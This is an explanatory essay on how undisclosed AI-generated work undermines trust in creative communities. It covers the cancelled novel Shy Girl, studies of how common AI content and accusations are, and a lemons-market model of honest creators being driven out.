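# How small amounts of undisclosed AI content erode trust in human creative communities

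## What do members of a creative community trust each other about?

In March 2026, Hachette Book Group cancelled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* on the suspicion that generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or music on request) had written much of it. According to the New York Times, as quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, it appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has pulled over evidence of AI use. Members of many creative communities (groups of artists, writers or musicians who make, share, judge or sell work among themselves) now also worry about undisclosed AI content, which is work made wholly or largely by generative AI and presented without saying so where the audience would expect human work.

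Ballard published the book herself in February 2025. It found readers quickly, and Hachette bought the rights, published a British edition that November and planned an American one for the following spring. The Washington Times (2026) reported that early reviews were good. But readers also began to complain about the prose. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* describes Reddit threads and a very long YouTube video in which people searched the text for signs of AI.

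Two pieces of evidence then mattered most. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection software, estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated. The New York Times used several detection tools in its own analysis and found patterns typical of AI prose, including gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. Both findings are inferences from the finished text about how it was made. It is also unclear which copy of the text Pangram tested. The newsletter thedreydossier found the web address of a piracy site embedded repeatedly in the company's public report, which suggests that the software read a pirated copy. The newsletter could not say how much, if at all, file conversion had changed that copy.

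A day after the newspaper presented its findings, Hachette dropped the American edition and withdrew the British one, which had sold about 1,800 copies. It said it was committed to "protecting original creative expression and storytelling". The A.V. Club reports that Hachette investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book, while Publishers Weekly (2026) reports only that the publisher had strong suspicions. Ballard denied using AI and told the Times that a friend who edited the book had used it without her knowledge. She said that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do" and that she was pursuing legal action.

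Hachette requires its authors to tell it about any AI use, so readers were relying on the publisher, and the publisher was relying on Ballard. If her account is right, she was in turn relying on an editor, and was deceived about the same thing her readers accuse her of hiding. Hannah Bowman, a literary agent, told Publishers Weekly that the greatest danger to the trade was mistrust, both between publishers and authors and between publishers and readers.

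### What people take on trust

What members trust each other about depends on the community. In a commission, a client pays an artist to draw something to order, often a character the client invented. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 members of a Chinese commission community for anime-style illustration, all of whom had taken part in public disputes over suspected AI use. Clients knew about AI tools but still paid human artists. They valued the labour and care, and they saw talking with the artist as part of what they were buying. They worried mainly that an artist might misrepresent the time and effort behind a picture, but also that an artist would feed their character designs into an AI model without asking. Most of the interviewees were accusers or go-betweens and only three were accused artists, so the account probably leans towards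 the clients' side.

Shen and colleagues point to earlier research that traces many of the norms of commissions to gift cultures, in which artistic labour has a social and moral value beyond its price. A fan fiction archive, where amateurs post stories about existing characters for free, is much closer to a pure gift culture than commissions are. Readers there give their time and comments in return, and a comment is partly a way of thanking the writer for their effort. A reader who comments on a story that a chatbot wrote in a minute is therefore thanking someone for work they didn't do.

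Members of a critique group, who read one another's drafts and suggest changes, also trust that their feedback will reach a person who can use it. A member might spend an evening explaining why the dialogue in the third chapter drags, expecting the writer to learn from it and one day do the same for her. If an AI wrote the chapter, whoever submitted it can still paste her notes back into the AI, but that isn't why she gave up her evening. Her complaint would be much the same however good the chapter was.

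Trust is most limited in a self-publishing market, where readers and writers are strangers and no editor has vetted the books. Someone who spends a few dollars on a romance may assume only that a person wrote it, whether under a real name or a pen name. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text. A reader therefore could not use the absence of a disclosure to identify which books in that sample were written by people.

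### Why the audience often cannot find out

In all of these places, the maker knows how the work was made and the audience does not. Economists call this hidden information and have long studied how it can damage markets. The best-known example is the lemons problem, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad pay an average price for both, so sellers of good products leave.

The origin of a work is especially hard to check. Reading a novel doesn't reveal who wrote it the way a few months of driving reveals a used car's bad gearbox. Even a second reading may not settle the question, because most of the writing took place in private. Examining the finished work more closely helps only a little. Shen and colleagues cite an online experiment in which 12,500 participants judged whether AI had made an image. They were right about 62% of the time, not far above chance.

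Even people who work closely with a writer can end up unsure how a work was made. In November 2026 the trade press reported that a British agent, Sara O'Keefe, had dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, had already sold to several publishers. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe said that she had asked Mertens about AI before signing her, that their contract prohibited it, and that she had seen eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. She still thought there was "a significant question-mark over the novel". Mertens denies using AI and offers the same kind of material, drafts and handwritten notes, in her defence, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. A few months earlier, Jerry Falade's agents had withdrawn his crime novel from an offer reported at more than two million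 dollars because they could no longer establish how he had written it, according to *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026). Falade also says he is innocent.

In these cases, hidden information protects dishonest makers, but it also leaves honest ones with no sure way to prove how they made their work. Rachel Noorda, who studies the book industry, asked Publishers Weekly how authors who have not used AI are supposed to prove the "humanness" of their writing. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese report on an investigation by the magazine Wired, found no generally accepted method of showing that a work is entirely human.

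### From spelling help to full generation

A writer who "uses AI" may have it do anything from correcting her spelling to writing the whole book. In between, she may ask it to suggest a title, comment on the order of her chapters, rewrite clumsy sentences, or draft a scene from her outline. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe online communities whose members trade recipes for turning a one-line premise into a finished novel. Illustrators may look at AI pictures for inspiration, trace them, borrow a pose, or have AI make the finished image.

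Undisclosed AI content, as defined above, takes in only the upper part of this range, since AI must have made the work wholly or largely. Corrected commas do not count. But where "largely" begins is open to dispute, and people who need a line have drawn it in different places and with different instruments:

| Who draws the line | What the line depends on |
|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Whether AI supplied any text, characters or plot in the manuscript |
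| Hachette Book Group | Whether the use is "operational" or "creative" |
| *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* | Whether AI produced the creative heart of the work or merely assisted |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | The share of text that a detector flags: none, up to 25%, or more |
| Shen and colleagues' interviewees | No agreed line; whether human skill and judgement stayed central |

The strictest of these rules comes from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, which tells its members to inform their publisher of any AI-generated material. Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) admits that its own distinction is hard to apply in such a creative trade. This has become awkward for the company. RealClearBooks' *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (2026) reports that Hachette has been negotiating with a firm whose AI software makes editorial corrections, and asks how that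 differs from the editing that Ballard blames for the trouble with her book. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, sorts uses of AI by what the machine contributed. That seems closest to what audiences care about, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

Counting flagged text is easier but can mislead. A contributor to Fortune (2026) ran an article through the detector that had scored *Shy Girl*, and it was rated 82% AI-generated. The writer reported using AI to fix the punctuation and debate the structure, but said the ideas and argument were their own. If so, the share of sentences that sound machine-written can differ greatly from the share of the thinking that a machine did. The same distinction matters for Ballard's defence, because an editor who ran her whole manuscript through an AI tool could have kept her plot while changing nearly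 every sentence.

### Why origin matters when the result looks as good

Some people mind when a picture or story comes from AI, even if it is just as good as one a person would have made. They have at least four reasons.

One thing members trust each other about is effort. A client who commissions a drawing wants somebody to have spent time on it, much as one might want a friend to have written a letter personally. Shen and colleagues review experiments in which people rated works labeled as AI-made lower on composition and expressiveness than comparable works labeled as human-made. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* calls such preferences about how a thing was made "process preferences" and finds them common in art.

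A second reason is communication. The same article quotes the novelist Jay Caspian Kang, who thinks people read and look at paintings partly "to see the self in another self". On this view, a reader who unknowingly spends a week reading an AI-generated novel has misunderstood what she was doing, even if she enjoyed it. The Authors Guild similarly writes that readers want a human connection with an author and feel cheated when they learn there was none.

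Members trust each other to be fair when they compete or take turns. They may see it as unfair when someone who spent a minute on a prompt receives the same praise or fee as someone who spent a month on a painting. Many writers also object to the tools themselves because they were trained on people's books without permission. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that accused it of downloading copyrighted books from pirate sites.

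The last reason is livelihood. In the market that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured, the number of books selling in a quarter grew about 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew about 9-fold, so the average selling book earned less. Unlike the other reasons, this one involves a harm that comes from competition and needs no deception. Cheap books would crowd out more expensive ones even if every cover were honestly labeled, as long as readers kept buying the cheap ones.

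The opposing view, that only the result should count, has respectable precedents. Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" that critics pay too much attention to authors and should attend to readers instead, and publishers have sold ghostwritten memoirs for generations without any legal duty to say so. Some evidence supports the view too. In an experiment by Grassini and Koivisto, which Shen and colleagues describe, participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones and on the whole preferred the AI images. Their bias against AI art came from their belief about who had made a picture. People who think only the result counts will call that a prejudice, and will add that the early admirers of *Shy Girl* had read the same words that later readers found repulsive.

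*Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* replies to Barthes that the shared humanity of author and reader still matters a lot, even if the author's intentions may matter little. It also denies that ghostwriting is a true parallel, which is understandable because a ghostwriter is a person and the reader is still in touch with a human mind. The reply works less well for effort, because the celebrity on the cover did not put in the effort either. The view that only results matter perhaps suits some settings far better than others. It is plausible for a thriller that a stranger buys for a train journey, but it makes little sense in a critique group, where feedback on a draft is also meant to help the writer improve.

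It also gives an audience no reason to want the origin hidden, though the maker may have one. When the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* mentioned in 2023 that AI had generated the opening credits, the public outcry was immediate, which gives other producers a reason not to disclose their own use of AI. American copyright law gives them another, because it protects only human authorship.

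Communities that want to know where work comes from have three main tools, all of which appear in the cases above. Disclosure means the maker says that AI had a part in the work, and ideally what part, as Hachette asks its authors to do. Provenance is evidence of who made a work, when and how, such as the eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country*. A ban forbids AI work altogether, like the clause in O'Keefe's contract with Mertens.

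## How common is hidden AI content, and how common is suspicion of it?

The first researchers to count AI images in online art communities found few. AI now makes about half of the new music on at least one platform. Neither finding shows how much undisclosed AI content a member of a creative community encounters, because "the share of AI work" can mean three quantities that sometimes differ widely.

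The share uploaded is the proportion of new works that AI made, and it matters most to people who have to look at everything, such as a magazine's first reader or a forum's moderators. The share seen is the proportion of AI works in what people read, watch or hear, which depends on what a platform recommends and what its users choose. The share people believe exists is a guess, but it probably matters most for trust. A reader who thinks chatbots wrote half the stories in an archive will be wary of the next one, even if the true figure is one in two hundred.

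### Art communities on Reddit in 2022 and 2023

Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) studied 57 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*. From 276 candidates, they chose those about visual art whose posts were available in a public archive running to the end of 2023, excluding one devoted to AI art. In their rules or descriptions, 24 of the subreddits banned AI images and the other 33 did not mention AI.

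The researchers then searched the titles, texts and comments of posts containing an image or video for 68 words and phrases, such as the names of image generators. After removing bots and spammers, they had about 28,400 pieces of text from 14,574 posts. Because someone may mention an image generator only to complain about it, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort each text by whether it implied that AI had made the attached image. They checked 300 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 93% of those on titles, 82% on comments by the poster and 84% on comments by other people. The score for titles is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would have been right 87% of the time.

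The researchers found 5,998 posts where the poster had said or implied that AI made the image, and 4,375 where somebody else had said so. Only 576 posts were in both groups. Together, admitted and suspected posts made up 0.49% of all image posts in 2022 and 2023. A member who looked at fifty randomly chosen images a day would have seen one of these posts about every four days.

That low number shows how rarely AI came up in connection with a particular picture, not how much undisclosed AI content there was. In about six in ten of the posts the researchers found, the poster admitted using AI, so nothing was hidden. The rest were accusations, and Matatov and colleagues did not try to establish whether they were right. The count also misses AI images that their posters kept quiet about and nobody questioned, and the researchers think there were probably some.

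Admissions and accusations also followed different trends. Admitted posts rose in early 2022, when a single account contributed 602 of them, and peaked in August, the month the free image generator Stable Diffusion came out, before falling. Accusations took off at about the time admissions peaked, stayed at their highest level until January 2023 and remained fairly common afterwards. The counts don't show why admissions fell. The novelty of AI pictures may have worn off, or new rules may have discouraged people from posting them, in which case the accusers were pursuing a shrinking problem. People may also have kept posting AI pictures but stopped saying so, in which case the continuing suspicion was reasonable.

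Newcomers to the forum made about a quarter of the posts that openly shared AI images, but less than 7% of image posts in general. Where the rules banned AI, only 8.6% of these newcomers posted again a month or more later, compared with 23.5% of all newcomers. Where there was no rule, the two rates were almost the same. Admissions may therefore have fallen partly because members who openly used AI left.

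About a fifth of the accused posts drew their first accusation within an hour of going up. Because some posts take longer to find an audience, the researchers also timed accusations from the first comment of any kind. By that measure, about 40% came within an hour in forums with a ban, and fewer than 30% in forums without a rule.

The tone of the accusations worsened during 2023, mostly where no rule existed:

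| Share of accusing comments that were negative | January to March 2023 | October to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forums that banned AI images | 39% | 42% |
| Forums with no rule on AI | 28% | 51% |

Matatov and colleagues suggest that forums with a ban may have controlled AI posts better, or that members of the other forums may have turned against AI. The comparison is slightly imprecise because some forums probably adopted their bans partway through the period.

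Accused posts also had more upvotes and comments than other posts. The researchers half-jokingly call this "Botwin's Law": the more attention a work gets, the more likely someone is to say AI made it. This is partly because a picture with more viewers has more potential accusers, and a post without comments can't contain an accusation. Still, members saw accusations more often than the share of accused posts would suggest, because they spent much of their time on popular posts.

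These findings are dated, because the data end in 2023 and image generators have improved a great deal since. Later measurements come from other kinds of places, and their results are more mixed.

### Accusations in book reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analyzes Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, collected in late February and early March 2026. The main analysis covers the 863 critical reviews (one to three stars). A language model scored each from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, with instructions to ignore reviews of books that were merely about AI. Dibia counted a score of 5 or more as an accusation. Thirty-eight reviews (4.4%) met that threshold, although on closer reading two of them did not allege AI authorship.

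| Category | Critical reviews | Share alleging AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 0.8% |

The top figure, 35.1%, comes from only 13 reviews of three books. Nine of those reviews were of *The ChatGPT Millionaire* and made up half of its critical reviews in the sample. The figure therefore reflects those three books more than a genre.

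Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. Often a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" as a general complaint about dull or formulaic writing, which Dibia calls ambient suspicion. Two such reviews attacked books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In corroborated suspicion, several reviewers independently accuse the same book and point to specific evidence. One review of a herbal guide said that its author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. A buyer of a colouring book noticed a little figure with leaves growing out of its head. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers cited specific evidence for four of them.

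Such evidence was fairly rare. Of the 36 genuine accusations, seven rested mainly on visible AI output or an apparently invented author, and another seven gave no reason. Most of the others cited the prose style, thin content or poor writing. Many accusers were inferring a book's origin from its quality.

A book's subject seems to have affected whether reviewers blamed AI for its flaws. Among reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Reading about chatbots may simply make people think of them. Books about AI may also contain more AI text, which would fit with Dibia's finding that self-published books drew more suspicion than those from established publishers. We can't tell from reviews alone which explanation is right.

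The 4.4% describes the most visible criticism, not the share of readers who suspected AI, because Dibia took the critical reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and added extra one-star reviews. That sample leaves out readers who were happy with a book. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, for example, averaged 4.1 stars over 4,603 reviews. The accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, but this is weak evidence that suspicion is harmless, because a book whose sales had collapsed under suspicion would not have been on the lists.

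These were also mostly practical books. Someone who buys a guide to a security exam wants correct answers and may care less about who wrote it than a reader of *Shy Girl* did.

### Where AI work is no longer rare

Music is the clearest case. The streaming service Deezer runs new tracks through its own AI detector. In August 2025 the detector found nearly 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of uploads (Michigan Public, 2025). By November it was finding over 50,000 a day, or 34% of uploads, according to a Deezer press release (2025). Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives almost 75,000 a day for April 2026. In October 2026 the figure was nearly 90,000 a day, and AI-generated tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

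Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Wendel adds that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone had software play the tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. The rate across Deezer's whole catalogue was 8%. If 85% of AI music streams are still fraudulent, streams of AI music by real listeners make up less than half a percent of all streams. Most of the uploaded AI tracks seem to have almost no audience.

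Deezer is partly responsible for this. The company keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives that as the reason so few people hear them. Deezer also labels these tracks, so listeners can find out what they are even if the uploader said nothing.

Listeners on services other than Deezer may hear more AI music without knowing it. Deezer found AI tracks in the playlists of 43% of the users who moved to it from other services. One AI song among several hundred would be enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how much AI music these users played. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Still, the finding suggests that a low share of AI streams on a service that filters AI music doesn't reliably indicate the share on services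 that don't.

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has no such filter. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts there. They ran nearly a million posts through a detector that scores AI involvement from 0 to 1. Each 0.1 increase in a post's score was associated with about 1.5% more reactions and comments, compared with the same author's other posts. Most of that difference was associated with the posts' length and their having fewer links. People on LinkedIn are mostly not sharing creative work, and many may not care who drafted a business post. If AI posts attract slightly more attention than others, they probably make up at least as large a share of the posts people see there as of the posts uploaded.

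The web as a whole lies between these two cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of webpages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least central sites (those with the fewest important links pointing to them), such as those of small businesses and hobbyists, and 11.6% on the most central. Someone who mostly visits well-known sites would see less than half as much AI text as the overall figure suggests.

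The audience for AI work also differs between online galleries and markets. On Pixiv, a Japanese art site, AI raised the number of new works by half without a matching rise in views, according to research that Matatov and colleagues cite. On Amazon, however, AI-written novels reach the top sales ranks.

It seems plausible that hidden AI work is only a small part of what some communities share, especially where people post for one another rather than for money and moderators know the regulars. That seems wrong for other communities, especially those where anyone can upload thousands of works anonymously and earn a little from each, though even there people may see rather few of these works.

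### Why the true share is hard to know

Every way of counting AI work misses some of it. Admissions leave out everyone who keeps quiet, while accusations miss AI work that passes for human and include some human work that a reader disliked. Labels on social media are no better. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, found a higher proportion of labelled posts among more recent uploads, but explains that this could mean people were uploading more AI content, platforms were getting better at spotting it, creators were labelling more of their own work, or some mixture of these.

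Detection software can find undisclosed AI works, but it also misses some. Michigan Public reported that Deezer's research team has acknowledged that its tool recognises only the output of certain music generators and that people can get around it. AI images may be getting harder to detect. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several image detectors on AI images from 2023 to 2025 and found that they caught a smaller proportion of the newer ones. A count that relies on such a detector could therefore stay flat while the real number of AI images rose.

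Researchers can also choose a method that undercounts. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for AI text in 51 large subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They considered only fairly long posts and comments, and counted one as AI text only when their detector's confidence was at least 99%. By that standard, AI text was marginal on Reddit overall but reached up to 9% in some communities in some months. A few users often accounted for much of it. A platform-wide average can therefore hide a forum where AI text is common, and one prolific member might be enough to make it common in a small forum.

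The measured share of AI content also depends on which works are counted. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language webpages in July 2026. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the share was more than a third. Similarly, in a fan fiction archive with fifteen years of stories, AI could have written a tiny part of the whole collection but a large part of this week's new stories, which are the ones the regulars read and comment on.

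Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues both sampled the same public web archive and ran the same detector, a month apart, but their estimates were 10% and 24%. The second team also used another detector, corrected for both detectors' errors, included other languages and left out very short pages. These differences probably explain the gap, but they also show that any single percentage is weak evidence.

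Most of these detectors count text that a person wrote and AI edited along with text that AI wrote outright, though only the second, if undisclosed, is clearly hidden AI content. They also can't detect whether the maker disclosed the AI use somewhere, or whether the audience expected a person's work. An AI-written limerick adds the same amount to the count whether the poet who posts it includes a note saying AI wrote it or passes it off as her own.

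### What people believe

Even without better measurements, people guess how common AI content is, and some surveys suggest that their guesses are high. Americans in a Talker Research poll thought that half of the news stories they saw online involved AI in the text or images. World, which paid for the poll, had a commercial interest in the result because it runs a system for proving that internet users are real people. GovTech's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* reports a YouGov survey in which Americans who were unsure about something they saw online were six times as likely to assume that it was fake as that it was real.

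But people can also underestimate AI use. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) asked Americans how many others used chatbots to write or edit messages. The average guess was about 42%, which the study found was too low. Participants also thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues did so considerably less than the general population. If members of a small writing group make the same assumption about one another, they may underestimate how much of the group's work involves AI. Buyers in a large marketplace don't know the sellers personally, so they may overestimate it instead.

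A community can also grow more suspicious of AI content without getting better at identifying it, as the subreddit r/RealOrAI suggests. People post pictures and videos there, and other users try to work out whether AI made them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) followed the forum from May 2025 to April 2026, using posts where the submitter already knew the answer. Over the year, users became more inclined to say "AI". As a result, they caught somewhat more of the AI items but also misjudged more of the real ones, and their overall accuracy did not improve. People visit the forum to look for fakes, so they are likely to be more suspicious than members of an ordinary art community.

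## How can a few hidden AI works drive honest creators away?

Audiences can act on a guess about how many works are AI-made even when they cannot tell which ones. Readers who think that one story in ten came from a chatbot may give every story a little less time or money than they would give one they knew a person had written. Honest writers then lose out because others hid their use of AI, and some may decide that writing for this audience is no longer worth it. When they leave, the share of AI stories rises, and readers have reason to give even less.

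### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described this kind of spiral in the used-car trade. He used it to explain why a new car loses a lot of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. After a while, an owner knows whether her car is good or a lemon (American slang for a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who tend to keep them, so most of the used cars on sale are lemons.

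He also showed that a market can disappear altogether. Suppose that the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But if buyers cannot see quality and the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with a quality above 0.75 withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

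Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. He also pointed out that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the sellers as a group. A writer who spends a month on a story slightly raises what readers expect of the whole archive, and the people who post AI stories there share the benefit.

Howell and Potgieter (2023), in *AI-generated lemons*, applied the argument to AI text in scientific journals and on social media. They worried mainly that a mass of very cheap, poor text would crowd out better writing. They also thought readers would do better to look for credible evidence of who wrote a text than to try to tell human and machine writing apart. Dibia also cites Akerlof to make the point that people find it hard to judge a book before they buy it.

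In a creative community, though, even a well-made picture is a lemon to any client who would have paid less for it, or nothing, if she had known it was AI-generated.

### A model with two kinds of work

It is easier to see how many hidden AI works it would take to do serious damage if there are only two kinds of work. Say that the audience would give H for a work it knew to be human and L for a work it knew to be AI-made, and that it believes AI made a share s of all the works. If the audience can't tell which are which, it offers the average for every work:

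offer = (1 − s)H + sL

Each creator has a reservation return, r, which is the least reward in money or attention for which they will go on contributing. A creator leaves when the offer falls below r, and that happens once

s > (H − r) / (H − L)

The fraction is the creator's margin (how much they could lose before giving up) divided by how much less the audience values AI work.

Let H be 100 and L be 20. A creator with a reservation return of 60 leaves when the audience believes that more than half of the works are AI-made. A creator with a reservation return of 90 leaves when that believed share passes 12.5%, and one with a reservation return of 99 leaves when it passes 1.25%.

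Suppose 100 human creators contribute one work each to a community that also contains five hidden AI works. Assume for now that the audience knows how many works are AI-made but not which ones. The AI share is 5 out of 105, or 4.8%, and the offer falls from 100 to 96.2. Each honest creator loses less than 4% of what their work would otherwise earn.

If the creators' reservation returns are spread evenly from 60 to 100, the harm is limited. Nine or ten people want more than 96.2 and leave. Their departure raises the AI share to 5.2%, which lowers the offer to 95.8, and one more person leaves. The community then settles at about 89 human creators.

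But suppose that the reservation returns run evenly from 90 to 100, so that everybody has a thin margin. The same five AI works now drive everyone out:

| Round | Human creators at the start | AI share | Offer | Human creators who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.8% | 96.2 | 62 |
| 2 | 62 | 7.5% | 94.0 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 11.1% | 91.1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 31.3% | 75.0 | 0 |

The two communities have the same audience and the same AI works, but the one with thin margins has more creators close to quitting. When the offer drops by one point, that community loses ten creators, while the one with wide margins loses two or three. Each departure also makes the AI works a larger share of what is left.

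The effect also has a sharp threshold. Adding hidden AI works can make little difference until one more drives all the human creators away. With three AI works, the thin-margin community shrinks to about 64 human creators and stays there, but with four it empties over six rounds. In the wide-margin community, the threshold is between 17 and 18 AI works.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the reservation returns of a real community in this way, but we can still guess who has thin margins. An illustrator who barely covers her rent with commissions and could take an office job is probably close to her limit, while someone who writes stories for pleasure and would post them for three readers probably is not. Margins also depend on what else is available. An artist may be ready to leave one gallery because another would treat her better, but she has less reason to move if she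 expects the same suspicion everywhere.

The example also separates the effect of distrust from that of competition. If all five AI works had been accurately labelled, the audience would have offered 20 for each and 100 for every human work, and nobody would have left. Competition from openly labelled AI work would lower H itself, and labels would not restore it.

### Why belief matters as much as the true share

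The audience responds to the share of works it believes are AI-made, which may be far from the true share. A thin-margin community with no AI works would lose every creator if its audience came to think that one work in eight was AI-made. If the audience suspects nothing, it keeps offering 100 and the honest creators stay, however many AI works there are, so only the audience is cheated. This may be why exposing a single AI work can do so much damage, because it can change what people believe about hundreds of other works even though the number of AI works hasn't changed.

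For the same reason, the collapse in the table depends on readers paying attention. If they never revised the 4.8% figure, the thin-margin community would lose 38 people in the first round and then stop. Later rounds happen only if readers notice that honest creators have left and conclude that a larger share of the remaining work is AI-made. That seems more likely in a forum where the regulars know each other than in a marketplace with millions of listings.

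The number of AI works could also rise above five. Someone who can make a picture in a minute will accept a return close to zero, so a falling offer won't discourage them much. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models the choice to use AI on a platform that can sometimes detect AI work and label it. In the model, audiences discount AI work only when it is labeled. Creators whose audiences care a lot about authenticity avoid AI because they would lose the most if the platform caught them, while those with more tolerant audiences use it. If AI becomes good enough, though, everybody uses it. This suggests that communities that care most about authenticity might attract fewer hidden AI works, as long as there is a real chance of exposure.

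### Communities that pay in attention

In a critique group or a fan fiction archive, the reward for sharing work is comments and feedback, often from other creators. Economists study this sort of giving with public goods experiments, in which members of a group can keep their money or put it towards something that benefits the whole group.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students earned 1 point for each token they kept, while each token they contributed earned 0.4 points for everyone in the group, including themselves. If all four contributed everything, each would earn 32 points, compared with 20 if they all kept everything, but any one student could always earn more by contributing less.

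The researchers asked the students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, made up 55% of the students. Another 23% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The rest followed more complicated patterns or none. *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, which reports an earlier experiment by Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr, found a broadly similar mixture, with about half of the participants cooperating conditionally and about a third giving nothing.

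The students also played ten rounds in which the groups changed each time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions would have fallen even without free riders, because on average people only partly matched what they thought others would give. A critique group could decline the same way. If each member spent an hour on the first draft, and then 90% as long on each new draft as the others had spent on the previous one, each would spend about 21 minutes on the eleventh.

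Selfish people make groups less cooperative. In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) identified the selfish participants and formed groups with different numbers of them. The selfish members gave less, and so did the conditional cooperators in their groups. The effect grew with the number of selfish members. The results were the same whether or not participants knew the mix of people in their group.

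A member who posts AI stories to collect comments is rather like a free rider, since he takes other people's effort and puts in little of his own. Others may then give less feedback to everybody. If one story in twenty is AI-made, a reader who comments on every story wastes a twentieth of her time. But if the discovery makes her write half as many comments, honest writers lose half the comments she used to give them, which does much more damage than the AI stories themselves.

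The comparison isn't exact. The students chose how much to give, and nobody deceived them about who had made something. A person who posts AI stories may also be a generous reader of other people's work. The students were also anonymous and met new partners in each round, whereas members of a critique group can talk to each other, exclude a cheat or start a new group without him. And because giving can fade without any free riders, a drop in comments after AI arrives is weak evidence that AI caused the drop.

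### A laboratory market with hidden lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a lemons market in which the products were AI systems. They had 330 people make 30 decisions each: ten about whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Each right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

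Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. The researchers did not tell participants how many, but participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy rating for each system, which was a partial guide because a third of the lemons also had high ratings. A final group of 30 people, all facing nine lemons, had enough information to identify the one good system every time.

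| Lemons among the ten systems | Decisions handed to an AI system | Participants' estimates of the number of lemons | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | Too high | 36 |
| 6 | 48% | Too low | 24 |
| 9 | 33% | Too low | 8 (could be chance) |

The percentages in the second column combine people who saw ratings with people who saw only names, because the two groups handed over decisions about equally often. The ratings helped people choose better systems but didn't make them more willing to use one.

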